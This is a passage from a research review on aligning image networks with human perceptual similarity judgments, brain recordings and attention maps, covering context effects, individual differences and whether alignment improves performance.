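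Training on NIGHTS gave the best results for counting, clothing, segmentation and depth. BAPPS and the ImageNet triplets made little difference to counting and clothing, and THINGS made performance on them worse overall. But in a smaller set of classification tests, the original network usually did best, and BAPPS and the ImageNet triplets often reduced performance less than NIGHTS did. The exception was a test of an object's pose, where training on NIGHTS helped most.

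Sundaram and colleagues attribute NIGHTS's advantage to its intermediate level of detail, since pose, colour and count matter in many vision tasks. This is plausible, but the data sets also differ in how reliable their labels are. Every NIGHTS label has at least six unanimous votes, whereas a THINGS label is usually one person's choice, and people often disagree. Because the loss treats every label as certain, training on THINGS would push the network to reproduce minority answers.

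The poor result for THINGS therefore doesn't contradict the gains from gLocal and AligNet. Those methods use the same choices, but they limit how much the network changes, and AligNet also replaces single answers with estimated probabilities. A fairer comparison would use only THINGS triplets on which several people agreed, or NIGHTS triplets with a single vote each.

### Matching the regions people use

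Similarity judgments compare whole images, so they don't show which part of an image a person used. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) gets this information from two online games. In both games, a player selects the parts of a photograph that matter for recognizing the object, and a partner tries to name the object from those parts alone. A pixel's importance is the probability that players clicked on it.

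The larger game, ClickMe, covers 196,499 ImageNet photographs and pairs each player with the network VGG16. The smaller one, Clicktionary, covers 200 photographs and pairs two people.

Fel and colleagues calculate a network's saliency map, which shows how much the network's output would change if each pixel changed slightly. They measure agreement as the rank correlation between this map and the human one, divided by 0.66, the correlation between the maps of two groups of people. A score of 100% therefore means that the network's map matches the human map as closely as the two groups' maps match each other.

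The neural harmonizer adds this comparison to ordinary classification training:

L = L_class + λ₁ Σᵢ D(z(Pᵢ(g))⁺, z(Pᵢ(h))⁺) + λ₂ Σ θ².

Here L_class is the classification loss, g is the network's map, h is the human map and D is a distance based on squared differences. The last term penalizes large weights. Pᵢ produces a series of smaller, blurrier copies of a map, so the network has to match the human map at both fine and coarse scales. The function z shifts and scales a map to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the plus sign sets negative values to 0.

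Suppose a photograph of a beagle has only four regions: head, body, grass and sky. People give them importances of 8, 2, 1 and 1, which z turns into about 1.7, −0.3, −0.7 and −0.7. Setting the negative values to zero leaves only the head. If a network's importances are 1, 2, 8 and 1, the same steps leave only the grass, and the squared differences between the two maps add up to 5.9. Multiplying the network's importances by 10 doesn't change this sum. To reduce it, the network has to rely less on the grass and more on the head.

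### Accuracy and agreement with people

Before training any networks with the harmonizer, Fel and colleagues scored 84 existing ones on how well their maps agreed with human maps. DenseNet121 agreed most, but scored only 38%. Agreement declined among networks with higher ImageNet accuracy. ConvNeXt was the most accurate, at 85.8%, but its agreement was 22%, the same as that of BagNet33, which was 63% accurate. Half of the networks did no better than a single average of the human maps, which mainly marks the centre of the image, whatever the image shows.

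A saliency map describes a network's response to very small changes, so it may be a poor guide to what the network uses, and accurate networks may merely have less readable maps. The researchers also ran an experiment that measures use more directly. They showed 199 people photographs in which a noisy background hid everything except a chosen share of the important pixels. People had 550 milliseconds to decide whether each picture showed an animal. If a network uses the same features as people, then showing more of these pixels should improve its accuracy in the same way it improves theirs. More accurate networks again matched people less well, so a quirk of saliency maps is unlikely to explain the whole trade-off.

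Training with the harmonizer can avoid the trade-off. Fel and colleagues used it to train VGG16, ResNet50, EfficientNetB0 and a vision transformer on ClickMe maps. All four were more accurate than versions trained only to classify, and agreed with people more than any of the 84 existing networks did. ClickMe players may have learned to click on regions that help VGG16, because VGG16 was their partner. But harmonized networks also agreed better with the Clicktionary maps, for which players had a human partner.

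The 84 networks all date from 2022 or earlier, so the trade-off may not hold for newer ones such as DINOv3 and SigLIP2, which learned from different data and with different objectives. The closest recent evidence is about a different property, whether people can tell what a network's features respond to. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) tested six vision transformers and found no correlation between this property and performance on other tasks. Six models are too few to rule out a trade-off, and settling the question would require scoring the same networks against ClickMe maps.

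### Training on recordings from monkeys

Brain recordings could provide a signal that does not depend on any task people are given. In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023) used recordings from electrodes in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of macaques to try to address two weaknesses of image classifiers. Slightly altered adversarial images easily fool the classifiers, and the classifiers get different images wrong than people do.

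The researchers trained the network to classify images while also making one of its late layers more similar to the recorded activity. They measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA). Unlike an encoding model, CKA has no fitted weights, so only changes to the network can raise it. In the toy lizard network, for example, raising CKA with a brain region that tracks only animacy would require the network to represent greenness less strongly.

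Dapello and colleagues measured each network's similarity to recordings from monkeys left out of the training, to check that it had not just learned the peculiarities of particular animals. Across many versions of the training, networks that were more similar to IT also had more human-like error patterns and were more robust to adversarial images. Training on monkey recordings therefore improved agreement with people on a separate behavioural measure, which is more impressive than fitting more recordings better.

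The benefits extended to images with different statistics, but not to kinds of objects missing from the recordings. This suggests that the networks learned better representations of the objects in the recordings rather than a generally more brain-like way of seeing. The failure to generalize to new kinds of objects is also the method's main practical limit, because recording brain responses to a wide range of objects takes far more work than collecting clicks over the internet.

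IT neurons may not be an ideal model of robustness either. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022) measured how sensitive individual sites in macaque IT are to small, deliberately chosen changes in an image. Networks trained on adversarial images may already be as robust as these sites, as the title suggests. If so, copying IT more closely would make them little more robust, although it could still help an ordinary classifier.

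A broader comparison, *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025), found that specific alignment tests predict adversarial robustness much better than average alignment does. Making a network more similar to humans or brains therefore does not necessarily make it more robust.

### Training a brain model on human judgments

In *Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments*, Chong, Chen and colleagues (2026) used similarity judgments to improve models that predict brain scans, rather than using brain data to improve a vision network. Their eight participants had seen thousands of photographs in a scanner and had also arranged 100 of them on a screen by similarity.

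For each person, the researchers compared the similarities in the arrangement with the similarities between brain responses to the same photographs. The average rank correlation was only 0.146, but it was 0.198 when they used the encoding model's predicted responses instead, perhaps because the predictions are less noisy than the scans.

They then fine-tuned each encoding model with a two-part loss. The first part penalizes differences between the model's predicted brain responses and those of a frozen copy made before fine-tuning. The second is 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the similarities of the predicted responses and DreamSim's similarities for the same photographs. The fine-tuned models matched people's arrangements better, and versions of DreamSim adapted to each individual worked better still.

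With a correlation of only 0.146, scans of this kind can't simply replace similarity judgments, even when both come from the same person. The correlation may be low partly because scans and screen arrangements are both noisy and the comparison included early visual areas as well as higher ones, so it isn't evidence that brain activity has little to do with perceived similarity.

### One beagle in two poses

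Suppose a network represents photographs of a sitting beagle, a running beagle and a sitting basset hound. Perceptual judgments, attention maps and brain recordings would each teach it something different about these images.

In an odd-one-out task, participants who attend to what the animals are would probably keep the two beagles together. If the third picture were a sofa, they could do this without even noticing the breed.

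A NIGHTS triplet would compare the sitting beagle with two other beagles. If one is sitting and the other running, people will probably choose the sitting one, and the loss will push the running beagle away. The basset hound comes from a different prompt, so it never appears in the same triplet, and the loss doesn't prevent the sitting beagle from ending up closer to the sitting basset hound than to the running beagle. This would help a system that searches for pictures with the same composition, but hurt one that identifies breeds from nearest neighbours.

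The harmonizer treats each photograph separately. If people mark the head in all three, the network learns to rely on the head in each. The loss doesn't include distances between photographs, so it doesn't specify whether the two beagles should be close together. Relying on the head might make pose matter less as a side effect.

With brain recordings, how similarly the network should represent the two beagles depends on which neurons the electrodes happen to reach. If the recorded sites respond similarly to both beagles, raising CKA requires moving the network's representations of them closer together. If the sites also respond to pose, the representations have to preserve some of the difference. Nobody has to decide in advance whether breed or pose is more important.

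### Whether gains carry over

Training a network to match one kind of signal sometimes also improves its match with a similar one. Training on NIGHTS improved most networks' match with judgments about low-level distortions, and DreamSim's similarities helped brain models match people's arrangements of natural scenes. Dapello and colleagues found a gain across less similar signals, where training networks to match monkey neurons also made their errors more like people's. Gains most clearly fail to carry over between NIGHTS and THINGS, even though both consist of people's judgments about which images are alike.

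The amount of detail in a judgment seems to matter more than whether the signal comes from behaviour or the brain. Colin and colleagues found that people could interpret a network's features more easily when it arranged broad categories as people do. Closer agreement with people on fine perceptual differences did not make the features easier to interpret.

However, a change that improves a model's fit to both human behaviour and brain activity can affect the two differently. In Demircan and colleagues' study, models trained on the meta-learning tasks that gave the best match to human judgments were not consistently better than the alternatives at predicting activity in high-level visual areas. Most of the gain in predicting that activity came from meta-learning itself rather than the choice of tasks.

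These studies used different networks, images and amounts of data, so they can't show how much each signal contributes. One could find out by training one copy of the same network on each of THINGS, NIGHTS, ClickMe and IT recordings, with the same number of images, and testing every copy against all four.

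## Similarity that changes with context and between people

A network usually represents each image as one vector, whatever signal it learns from, so the similarity between any two images is fixed. Training it to match human judgments therefore assumes that people have a single similarity structure. Philosophers and psychologists questioned this assumption long before researchers trained networks this way.

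### Similar in what respect

In a 1972 essay, published in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020), the philosopher Nelson Goodman attacked the idea that two things can simply be similar. He considered the proposal that two things are more similar if they share more properties. If membership of any group counts as a property, this proposal makes every pair equally similar. In a world containing only a cat, a dog and a candelabra, the cat and the dog share two groups, one with just the two of them and one with all three. The cat and the candelabra also share two. In a world of n things, any two share exactly 2ⁿ⁻² groups.

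Counting only important properties would break the tie, but importance depends on who is comparing and why. At an airport check-in desk, a bystander may compare suitcases by shape and colour, while the pilot cares about their weight and the owners about their destination. Goodman also describes what amounts to an odd-one-out triplet of glasses, which hold water, hydrochloric acid and water dyed red. Someone judging by colour would pick the dyed water as the odd one out, while a thirsty person who knew what the glasses held would pick the acid.

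Specifying the respect in which two things are similar removes the ambiguity, but Goodman argued that it also makes the word "similar" superfluous. Saying that two suitcases are similar in having the same destination adds nothing to saying that they have the same destination. He also thought that similarity maps based on laboratory judgments create a measure of similarity rather than reveal one people already use.

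*Similarity After Goodman* (2011) uses later psychological theories to argue that Goodman's critique of similarity contains valuable insights but doesn't justify dismissing similarity altogether. The THINGS data support this view, because participants agreed with one another far more often than chance even though nobody told them which respect to use. However, their agreement only shows how people judge similarity in that task, with no particular purpose in mind.

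### When A is more like B than B is like A

Distances are the same in both directions, but similarity judgments may not be. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, therefore represented things as sets of features instead of points in space. In his contrast model, the similarity of a to b is

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A).

Here A ∩ B contains the features that a and b share, A − B those that only a has, and B − A those that only b has. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. Tversky proposed that when people are asked how similar a is to b, they focus on a, so a's distinctive features count for more than b's and α is greater than β.

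Suppose the features of a capital letter are its straight lines, each with a prominence of 1. E has four lines, and F has three of them. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, F is more similar to E (3 − 0 − 0.2 = 2.8) than E is to F (3 − 0.8 − 0 = 2.2).

Tversky found this pattern in an experiment in which 32 people saw two letters flash up in turn and said whether they were the same. One letter in each pair was a standard that the participant knew in advance. People mistakenly called the two letters the same 17.1% of the time when the other letter was contained in the standard, as F is in E, and 12.4% of the time when the standard was contained in the other letter. People also gave higher ratings, on average, when asked how similar a less prominent country was to a more prominent one than when asked the reverse.

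A geometric model can account for asymmetric similarity by combining a symmetric similarity with a property of each item. In *Modelling Asymmetric Similarity with Prominence*, Johannesson (1997) credits Nosofsky with showing that asymmetries often have this form. Johannesson's own model multiplies the symmetric similarity of i and j by the prominence of j divided by that of i. In the letter example, a symmetric similarity of 2.48 and a prominence for E about 1.13 times that of F give 2.8 in one direction and 2.2 in the other.

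Johannesson tested the formula on six people's ratings of 72 ordered pairs of countries. Its average relative error was 0.043, compared with 0.154 for a symmetric model. The formula has an extra adjustable value for every country, so a closer fit is expected. When he left out some of the ratings and predicted them, the formula matched or beat the symmetric model's best result only if no more than about 15 of the 72 were missing.

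Odd-one-out choices can't reveal such asymmetries because the task doesn't specify which image to compare with which. A network could therefore match these choices perfectly and still be wrong about directional questions, such as which photographs are most like a given one.

### When the other items matter

Tversky also claimed that the other items present can change how similar two things seem. He asked one group of 35 people whether Sweden, Poland or Hungary was most similar to Austria, and 49% chose Sweden. When another group had Norway as an option instead of Poland, only 14% chose Sweden, and the share choosing Hungary rose from 36% to 60%. Tversky explained that Norway and Sweden form a Nordic group, which leaves Austria to be grouped with Hungary.

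However, some people may simply have chosen Norway instead of Sweden. Norway received 26%, so if all of those people would otherwise have chosen Sweden, Sweden would have had 40%. The fall from 49% would then be 9 percentage points (about three people) instead of 35.

Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, examined this problem in two preregistered replications. They reproduced the original effect, averaging 4.75%, but found no sign of it once they ruled out vote-splitting. One way to rule it out is to have people rank the options, because adding Norway should change whether Sweden ranks above Hungary only if the similarities themselves have changed. FORRT's *Features of similarity*, an entry in an online replication atlas, gives the remaining effect as 0.41%, which was not statistically significant.

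Other evidence for context effects is harder to explain with fixed similarities. In *Similarity in context*, Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt (1997) found that people reliably judged a target to be more similar to A than to B, to B than to C, and to C than to A. No set of fixed distances from the target can produce this cycle.

Similarity judgments can also depend on how the question is worded. In one of Tversky's experiments, 67% of people said West and East Germany were more similar to each other than Ceylon and Nepal were. In another group, 70% said the two Germanys were more different from each other than Ceylon and Nepal were. A single distance per pair can't explain both majorities, but the contrast model can if people give more weight to shared features when judging similarity than when judging difference.

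### Changing the weights instead of the positions

Nosofsky kept the geometric space but allowed its dimensions to have different weights in different tasks. In *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, he made a map of 16 items from the errors people made when identifying them, then used it to predict how people would sort the same items in four categorization tasks. The predictions were accurate, but they relied on the key assumption that people attend to different dimensions in different tasks. Nosofsky and Johansen add that people's sensitivity to distance can also change.

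For a network's vectors, one can write this idea as

s(i, j | c) = Σₖ wₖ(c) xᵢₖ xⱼₖ,

which is Peterson and colleagues' weighting formula with weights that depend on the context c. In the toy lizard network, a weight of 0.1 on greenness makes the lettuce the odd one out, which suits someone sorting animals from food. A weight of 1 makes it the dog, which suits someone collecting green things. A fixed linear transform has to settle on one answer.

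### The deer, the dog and the canoe

Frieda Born, Tom Neuhäuser and colleagues apply this idea to image networks in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (April 2026). Their model receives three images and a fourth that serves as context. It first applies the same linear transform to each of the three images, whatever the context, and scales the results to length 1:

uᵢ = (Wxᵢ + b) / ‖Wxᵢ + b‖.

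A single learned layer then turns the vector of the context image into a matrix B(c). The similarity of images i and j in that context is

s(i, j | c) = uᵢᵀ A(c) uⱼ, where A(c) = B(c)ᵀ B(c).

This equals the dot product of B(c)uᵢ and B(c)uⱼ. The vectors have 768 numbers, but B(c) has only 16 or 32 rows, so A(c) has low rank and compares the images along at most 32 directions in each context. The usual softmax turns the three similarities into probabilities.

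As in the global transform, penalties pull both W and A(c) towards the identity matrix. But A(c) keeps at most 32 of 768 directions, so it can't come close to the identity, and its penalty can't preserve most of the original structure.

The data come from Roads and Love, who showed people a query photograph from ImageNet surrounded by eight others and asked them to choose the two most like it. Born and colleagues combined the two chosen images with each of the six rejected ones to make six triplets. The query became the context, and the rejected image became the odd one out. After removing triplets with two images from the same class, they had about 1.25 million trials and set aside about 126,000 for testing.

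One triplet shows a horse-drawn cart, a dog and a canoe, with a deer as context. A model with only the fixed transform pairs the cart with the canoe, since both are vehicles, and picks the dog as the odd one out. The human answer is the canoe. The context-sensitive model also picks the canoe, because it gives more weight to what the animals have in common, which moves the cart closer to them.

The table shows accuracy on the test trials.

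| | Original vectors | Fixed transform | With context | Gain from context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% | 6.7 points |
| SigLIP | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% | 10.0 points |
| ViT | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% | 7.9 points |
| DINOv2 + AligNet | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% | 8.9 points |
| SigLIP + AligNet | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% | 9.0 points |
| ViT + AligNet | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% | 8.7 points |

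The abstract's "up to a 15% improvement" is relative to the accuracy of the fixed transform, not a gain of 15 percentage points. The relative gains range from 11.2% to 17.4%, so 15% is the gain for the best AligNet model, not the largest gain overall. An appendix gives slightly different gains for three of the six models, but all its gains are between 7.9 and 9.2 percentage points.

AligNet had already brought the three networks much closer to human judgments, yet using context improved the AligNet versions about as much as the originals. Adding another fixed transform to the AligNet versions gained at most 2.4 points. Better fixed vectors therefore don't seem to replace information about context on this task. Context did nearly replace AligNet for SigLIP, since the context-sensitive model scored almost the same with or without it. ViT still gained 13.3 points from AligNet when the model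 used context.

### A simpler explanation for the gain

These figures may overstate how much context changes people's similarity judgments. Roads and Love asked participants to choose the two images most like the query, not to pick an odd one out, so a model could often get the right answer by rejecting the image least like the context.

The context-sensitive model can learn this rule. Suppose B(c) has a single row, equal to the deer's vector. The similarity of two images is then the product of their similarities to the deer. If the similarities to the deer are 0.6 for the dog, 0.5 for the horse-cart and 0.1 for the canoe, the products are 0.30 for dog and cart, 0.06 for dog and canoe, and 0.05 for cart and canoe. The dog and cart are the most similar pair, so the canoe is the odd one out, even though the model has learned nothing about how a deer changes the way people see a cart.

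Born and colleagues acknowledge that their conversion assumes the two chosen images are more similar to each other than to the rejected ones, though the original task did not require this. But they compare their model only with versions that can't use the context image. Scoring the simple rule on the same trials would show how much of the gain the rule explains. A stronger test would use real odd-one-out choices from people with and without a context image in view.

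Each trial also has only one person's answer, so it is unclear whether the deer would lead most people to group the cart with the dog or whether that participant would have grouped them without the deer.

### Fitting a model to one person

Individual differences could be large, since people in the THINGS experiments agreed with themselves far more than with one another. In an October 2026 study of brain models, Chong and colleagues tested whether a model can learn such differences from little data. They had only one arrangement of the same 100 photographs from each of eight participants, made in at most 45 minutes.

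The researchers left DreamSim unchanged but learned a separate set of weights on its 1,792 features for each person. The personalised similarity of two images is the cosine between their reweighted feature vectors, and a penalty keeps the weights close to 1. To test the weights on new images, the researchers fitted them to 80 photographs and predicted the similarities among the other 20. The average rank correlation with a person's own arrangement was 0.245 for ordinary DreamSim and 0.314 for the personalised version, which did better for all eight people.

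They then used both versions of DreamSim to fine-tune models that predict each person's brain responses. The correlation between the models' similarities and that person's judgments rose from 0.192 before fine-tuning to 0.287 with ordinary DreamSim and 0.377 with the personalised version. However, the models' accuracy at predicting brain responses fell by an average of 7.1% of its original value with ordinary DreamSim and 9.2% with the personalised version.

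Some of the benefit of personalisation may come from fitting DreamSim to natural scenes rather than to each person, because DreamSim learned from choices about generated images. One could check this by fitting one set of weights to seven people's arrangements of natural scenes and testing it on the eighth person's.

A second result is better evidence of individual differences. For each of the 28 pairs of participants, Chong and colleagues measured how similar the two people's arrangements were, then checked whether pairs with more similar arrangements also had more similar models. The correlation was 0.77 for personalised DreamSim and 0.51 for the brain models tuned with it. For brain models tuned with ordinary DreamSim, it was −0.10, which was not statistically significant. One set of weights shared by everyone could not explain this pattern. However, eight participants are too few to show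 how much individuals usually differ.

### Culture, expertise and the people in the data

There is much less evidence about differences between groups of people. Evers and Lakens reanalyse a 2005 study by Zhou and colleagues that repeated one of Tversky's experiments in China and Australia. Participants saw a neutral face and chose which of three other faces was most similar to it. When one of the three was frowning and two were smiling, 6 of 30 Chinese participants chose the frowning face, compared with 14 of 31 Australians. When one was smiling and two were frowning, the groups were closer, with 21 of 30 Chinese and 21 of 34 Australian participants choosing the smiling face. This suggests a cultural difference, but we can't tell from a single question about drawn faces whether the groups would also differ on photographs of objects.

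Expertise probably matters too. Experiments have found that training people to sort things into categories can make members of the same category seem more alike. A birdwatcher may therefore judge the similarity of two warblers differently from someone who sees them only as small brown birds. Speakers of languages that categorize objects differently might also judge similarity differently, but these experiments did not test that.

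The data used in most alignment methods can't settle these questions because they pool everyone's answers. The original THINGS choices came from online workers in the United States, and AligNet extended such judgments to more than a million photographs. The participants in Tversky's experiments were all Israeli college students aged 18 to 28.

Pooling can also make disagreement look like uncertainty. Suppose half of a population are cooks, who always group a tomato with a lettuce rather than a cherry, and the other half are botanists, who always group it with the cherry. The pooled label gives each pair a probability of 0.5, as it would if everyone were unsure. A network trained on that label learns to predict equal probabilities, even though no cook or botanist finds the choice difficult. Asking the same people about the same triplet several times would distinguish the two cases, and a model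 with separate weights for each person could then learn both answers.

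## Whether closer alignment makes a network better

Even if everyone judged similarity alike, matching those judgments would not automatically make a network more useful. The claim that aligning a network improves it depends on three premises:

1. The change makes the network's similarities more human-like on images that played no part in the fitting.
2. Human similarity structure suits the tasks people want the network to do.
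3. The gain comes from that structure, not from extra training, a strong teacher or a helpful penalty.

An alignment score can support only the first premise. The other two require tests on other tasks and comparisons with suitable controls.

### Predicting how people learn

gLocal and AligNet both improved the match with human judgments on data sets that nobody had used to fit them. But these tests all asked people to compare images. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, examined whether alignment also predicts how people learn from images.

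In one task, 91 people each saw 120 photographs of THINGS objects and had to work out which of two dinosaurs would want each object as a gift. In the other, 82 people each made 60 choices between two images, trying to pick the more rewarding one. The hidden rule depended on how metallic, food-related or animal-related the objects were, as measured by dimensions that Hebart and colleagues derived from odd-one-out choices. No photograph appeared twice, so people had to generalize.

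As in the later meta-learning study, the researchers used a simple learner to predict people's next choices, here using vectors from each of 86 networks. Networks with higher odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS predicted these choices better, with a correlation of 0.54 for raw accuracy and 0.61 after fitting a transform. The correlation was only 0.35 for Peterson's ratings, absent for the NIGHTS judgments, and −0.48 for agreement with the ClickMe attention maps. The THINGS correlations are less impressive than they look because the hidden rules came from the same kind of choices about the same objects.

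Demircan and colleagues also compared networks before and after alignment with the harmonizer, DreamSim or gLocal. None of the three methods consistently made the networks better at predicting people's choices. This is surprising for gLocal, which should have had an advantage because it was trained on THINGS choices. Harmonized and gLocal networks learned the tasks more accurately on average than their original versions, so an alignment method can help a network learn a task without making it learn the task as people do.

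A linear transform can improve these predictions, however, as the matrix from Demircan and colleagues' meta-learning study did for category learning.

### When human structure suits a task

The toy lizard network shows why the second premise depends on the task. Suppose a system has one labelled animal, the dog at (1, 0), and one labelled plant, the lettuce at (0, 3), and gives every new image the label of the nearest example. The lizard at (1, 3) is 3 units from the dog and 1 unit from the lettuce, so the system labels it a plant. If a transform divides greenness by ten, the lizard is 0.3 units from the dog and still 1 unit from the lettuce, so the system correctly labels it an animal.

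If the two labels are instead "not green" and "green", the original network classifies the lizard correctly and the transformed one doesn't, so the transform has made the network better at one task and worse at another.

With many labelled examples, a classifier can learn its own weights for animacy and greenness, so the original arrangement matters less. Alignment should therefore help most when labels are scarce and the classes are ones people also find natural. gLocal's few-shot gains for CLIP fit this, since they were larger for broad classes than for textures. Training on NIGHTS likewise helped with counting and finding clothes, where appearance matters, but usually hurt ordinary classification.

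### The U-shaped relation

Performance may not rise steadily with alignment, even if human structure suits most tasks. In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) argue that both highly aligned networks and those with very low alignment should do well.

They imagine a teacher who has seen a new object and a student who has not. The teacher describes the object only by answering questions such as "Is it more like a cat than a candelabra?" The student uses the answers to place the object in its own representation. Let ε be the probability that teacher and student would answer such a question differently. If these disagreements occur at random, each answer gives the student at most

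C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of useful information. The student therefore needs at least 1/C answers for every one it would need from a teacher who always agreed with it.

| Disagreement (ε) | Useful bits per answer | Answers needed per useful bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |
| 70% | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
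| 100% | 1 | 1 |

At 50% disagreement, the answers give the student no information. At 90%, a student who knows the disagreement rate can reverse every answer and be right 90% of the time. Learning performance should therefore form a U when plotted against alignment.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested this on 491 image classifiers, measuring alignment with Peterson's six sets of ratings. For few-shot learning, they trained simple classifiers on between 1 and 80 labelled images per class from CIFAR-100. The most aligned networks did best, but the least aligned ones did better than those in the middle. Accuracy on three difficult sets of images showed the same order:

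| | Five most aligned | Five nearest the average | Five least aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A (photographs that models tend to misclassify) | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions) | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white sketches) | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

These differences could largely reflect how good the networks are at ordinary classification, since ImageNet accuracy correlates at 0.81 with accuracy on ImageNet-A. The researchers therefore corrected for ImageNet accuracy in their main analysis, which covered all 491 networks. The correlation between a network's squared distance from average alignment and its accuracy was 0.24 for ImageNet-A, 0.17 for ImageNet-R and 0.19 for sketches. For one-shot learning on CIFAR-100, alignment predicted about 20% of the variance. The effect was smaller for images of clothing and smaller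 still for handwritten digits, which look least like the photographs people rated.

### Why low alignment can go with good performance

The data show a U-shaped relationship between alignment and performance, but not that reversed answers cause it. In the theory, performance is worst when a network agrees with people only at chance level, but the statistical test measured each network's distance from the sample average. Those two points are the same only if the average network agrees with people no more than chance. That seems unlikely, because VGG's raw similarities had already explained 30% of the variance in the same ratings.

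A simpler explanation is that a network can contain useful information but weight it differently than people do. Sucholutsky and Griffiths found that BEiT models had very low alignment but high few-shot performance. A model can do this without reversing human similarities. Like the lizard network, it may have the right features at the wrong scale, which a classifier trained on a few labels can partly correct. Fitting a linear transform to human judgments and testing it on new images would help distinguish the explanations. If BEiT's alignment rose sharply on those images, its low raw score would mostly reflect weighting.

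The 491 networks are also not independent, since many are different sizes or versions of the same design. Almost all MobileNets had low to medium alignment and poor few-shot performance, while almost all NFNets had high alignment and medium to high performance. A few such families could account for much of the U shape.

### Why a correlation doesn't predict an intervention

Networks with different alignment scores usually differ in other ways too. Sucholutsky and Griffiths found that pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet tended to raise both alignment and few-shot performance. More varied data could therefore create a correlation between the two even if alignment did nothing to improve few-shot performance. Greater depth improved only alignment in ordinary ResNets and only few-shot performance in a later version of the design.

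Demircan and colleagues' study of human learning shows that a correlation of this kind can mislead. Across their models, those more similar to the human dimensions, as measured by centred kernel alignment, tended to predict people's choices better (a correlation of 0.67). They then compared networks that other researchers had trained on the same 15 million images with different losses. Networks trained with SimCLR, which uses images alone, were closer to the human dimensions than those trained with CLIP's loss. Yet the CLIP networks predicted people's choices better, the opposite of what the overall correlation would suggest. Captions may have given CLIP extra information.

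The gLocal experiments provide an even more direct counterexample. The naive transform matched human odd-one-out choices as well as gLocal did, but lowered CLIP's five-shot accuracy by 20 percentage points. The 2023 paper's conclusion that high alignment is often sufficient for good performance may hold for existing networks, but not for every way of raising alignment.

The paper also suggests that where high alignment is impractical, it may be better to avoid alignment altogether, because a small increase could move a network into the middle of the U-shaped curve. But the curve compares different networks, and increasing one network's alignment won't necessarily move it along that curve. AligNet nearly doubled ViT-L's accuracy on coarse triplets and also improved its classification from few examples.

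Learning to perform tasks can also improve alignment, reversing the direction of influence. In Demircan and colleagues' meta-learning study, training on tasks without human judgments increased alignment. Some aligned networks may do well because learning many tasks made them both capable and human-like.

### How much of the gain comes from human structure

The third premise has the most uneven support. When Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted gLocal to deliberately wrong choices, CLIP's gains disappeared, so the penalties and extra photographs alone don't explain those gains. The UnaligNet control showed that most of AligNet's improvement in one-shot classification came from SigLIP and the training method. Training on NIGHTS improved counting and clothing search much more than training on triplets made from ImageNet classes, which suggests that the content of the NIGHTS judgments mattered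 for those tasks.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also report that AligNet's gains on ImageNet-A are comparable to those of leading methods designed for robustness. AligNet is therefore useful whatever causes the gains, but the comparison doesn't show how much the human judgments contributed to them.

A more informative experiment would vary the amount of human structure while keeping everything else the same. Researchers could train several copies of one student on the same triplets, using labels that mix SigLIP's original probabilities and the human-fitted ones in different proportions. If human structure causes the gain, performance should improve steadily as the human-fitted share increases.

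### Whether people can understand the features

An aligned network could be worth having even without higher accuracy if people found it easier to understand. Colin and colleagues measured how well people understand the features of six vision transformers. Four (CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3) were foundation models, which serve as starting points for many tasks, and two (ViT-S and ViT-B) were ordinary classifiers.

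Sparse autoencoders split each network's representations into features. Participants saw images that strongly activated a feature, with heatmaps showing where it responded. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new image or described the feature in words. The analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 people. On a scale where 50 is chance, ViT-B scored 86 for clicks, while the foundation models ranged from 71 for DINOv2 to about 80 for CLIP and DINOv3. People's descriptions also fitted ViT-B's features better than any foundation model's features.

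No measure of understanding correlated significantly with performance on image classification, segmentation or grouping the parts of an object. Colin and colleagues conclude that capability and interpretability are unrelated. Six networks are too few to establish that, because with so few a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be significant. All the correlations with classification and segmentation were negative, from −0.48 to −0.77, so a substantial trade-off remains possible.

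People located features better in networks whose similarities matched human judgments of broad distinctions on THINGS, with a correlation of 0.84. The correlation for coarse Levels triplets was 0.71, but it was not significant. Neither were the correlations for fine distinctions, which were 0.20 for Levels and −0.41 for NIGHTS. The strongest predictor of how well people located features was how tightly a feature's response was concentrated in one part of the image, perhaps because a small region gives people a clearer clue than a diffuse one.

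The result for broad categories is hard to reconcile with the original networks' scores in the AligNet study. ViT-B had the lowest coarse accuracy of the five networks of its size in that study and DINOv2 the highest, but people in the clicking task located ViT-B's features best and DINOv2's worst. The two studies may have used differently trained versions of ViT-B or measured similarity differently. Running the clicking task on the same network before and after AligNet would avoid this problem and show whether alignment itself makes features easier to understand.

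### Learning human values

Some researchers hope that shared representations will also make AI systems safer. If a system groups actions as people do, it may need less feedback to learn which ones people object to. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, give the example of a household robot that steals candy and is told off. The robot should then infer that it must not do worse things that people consider similar, without trying them first.

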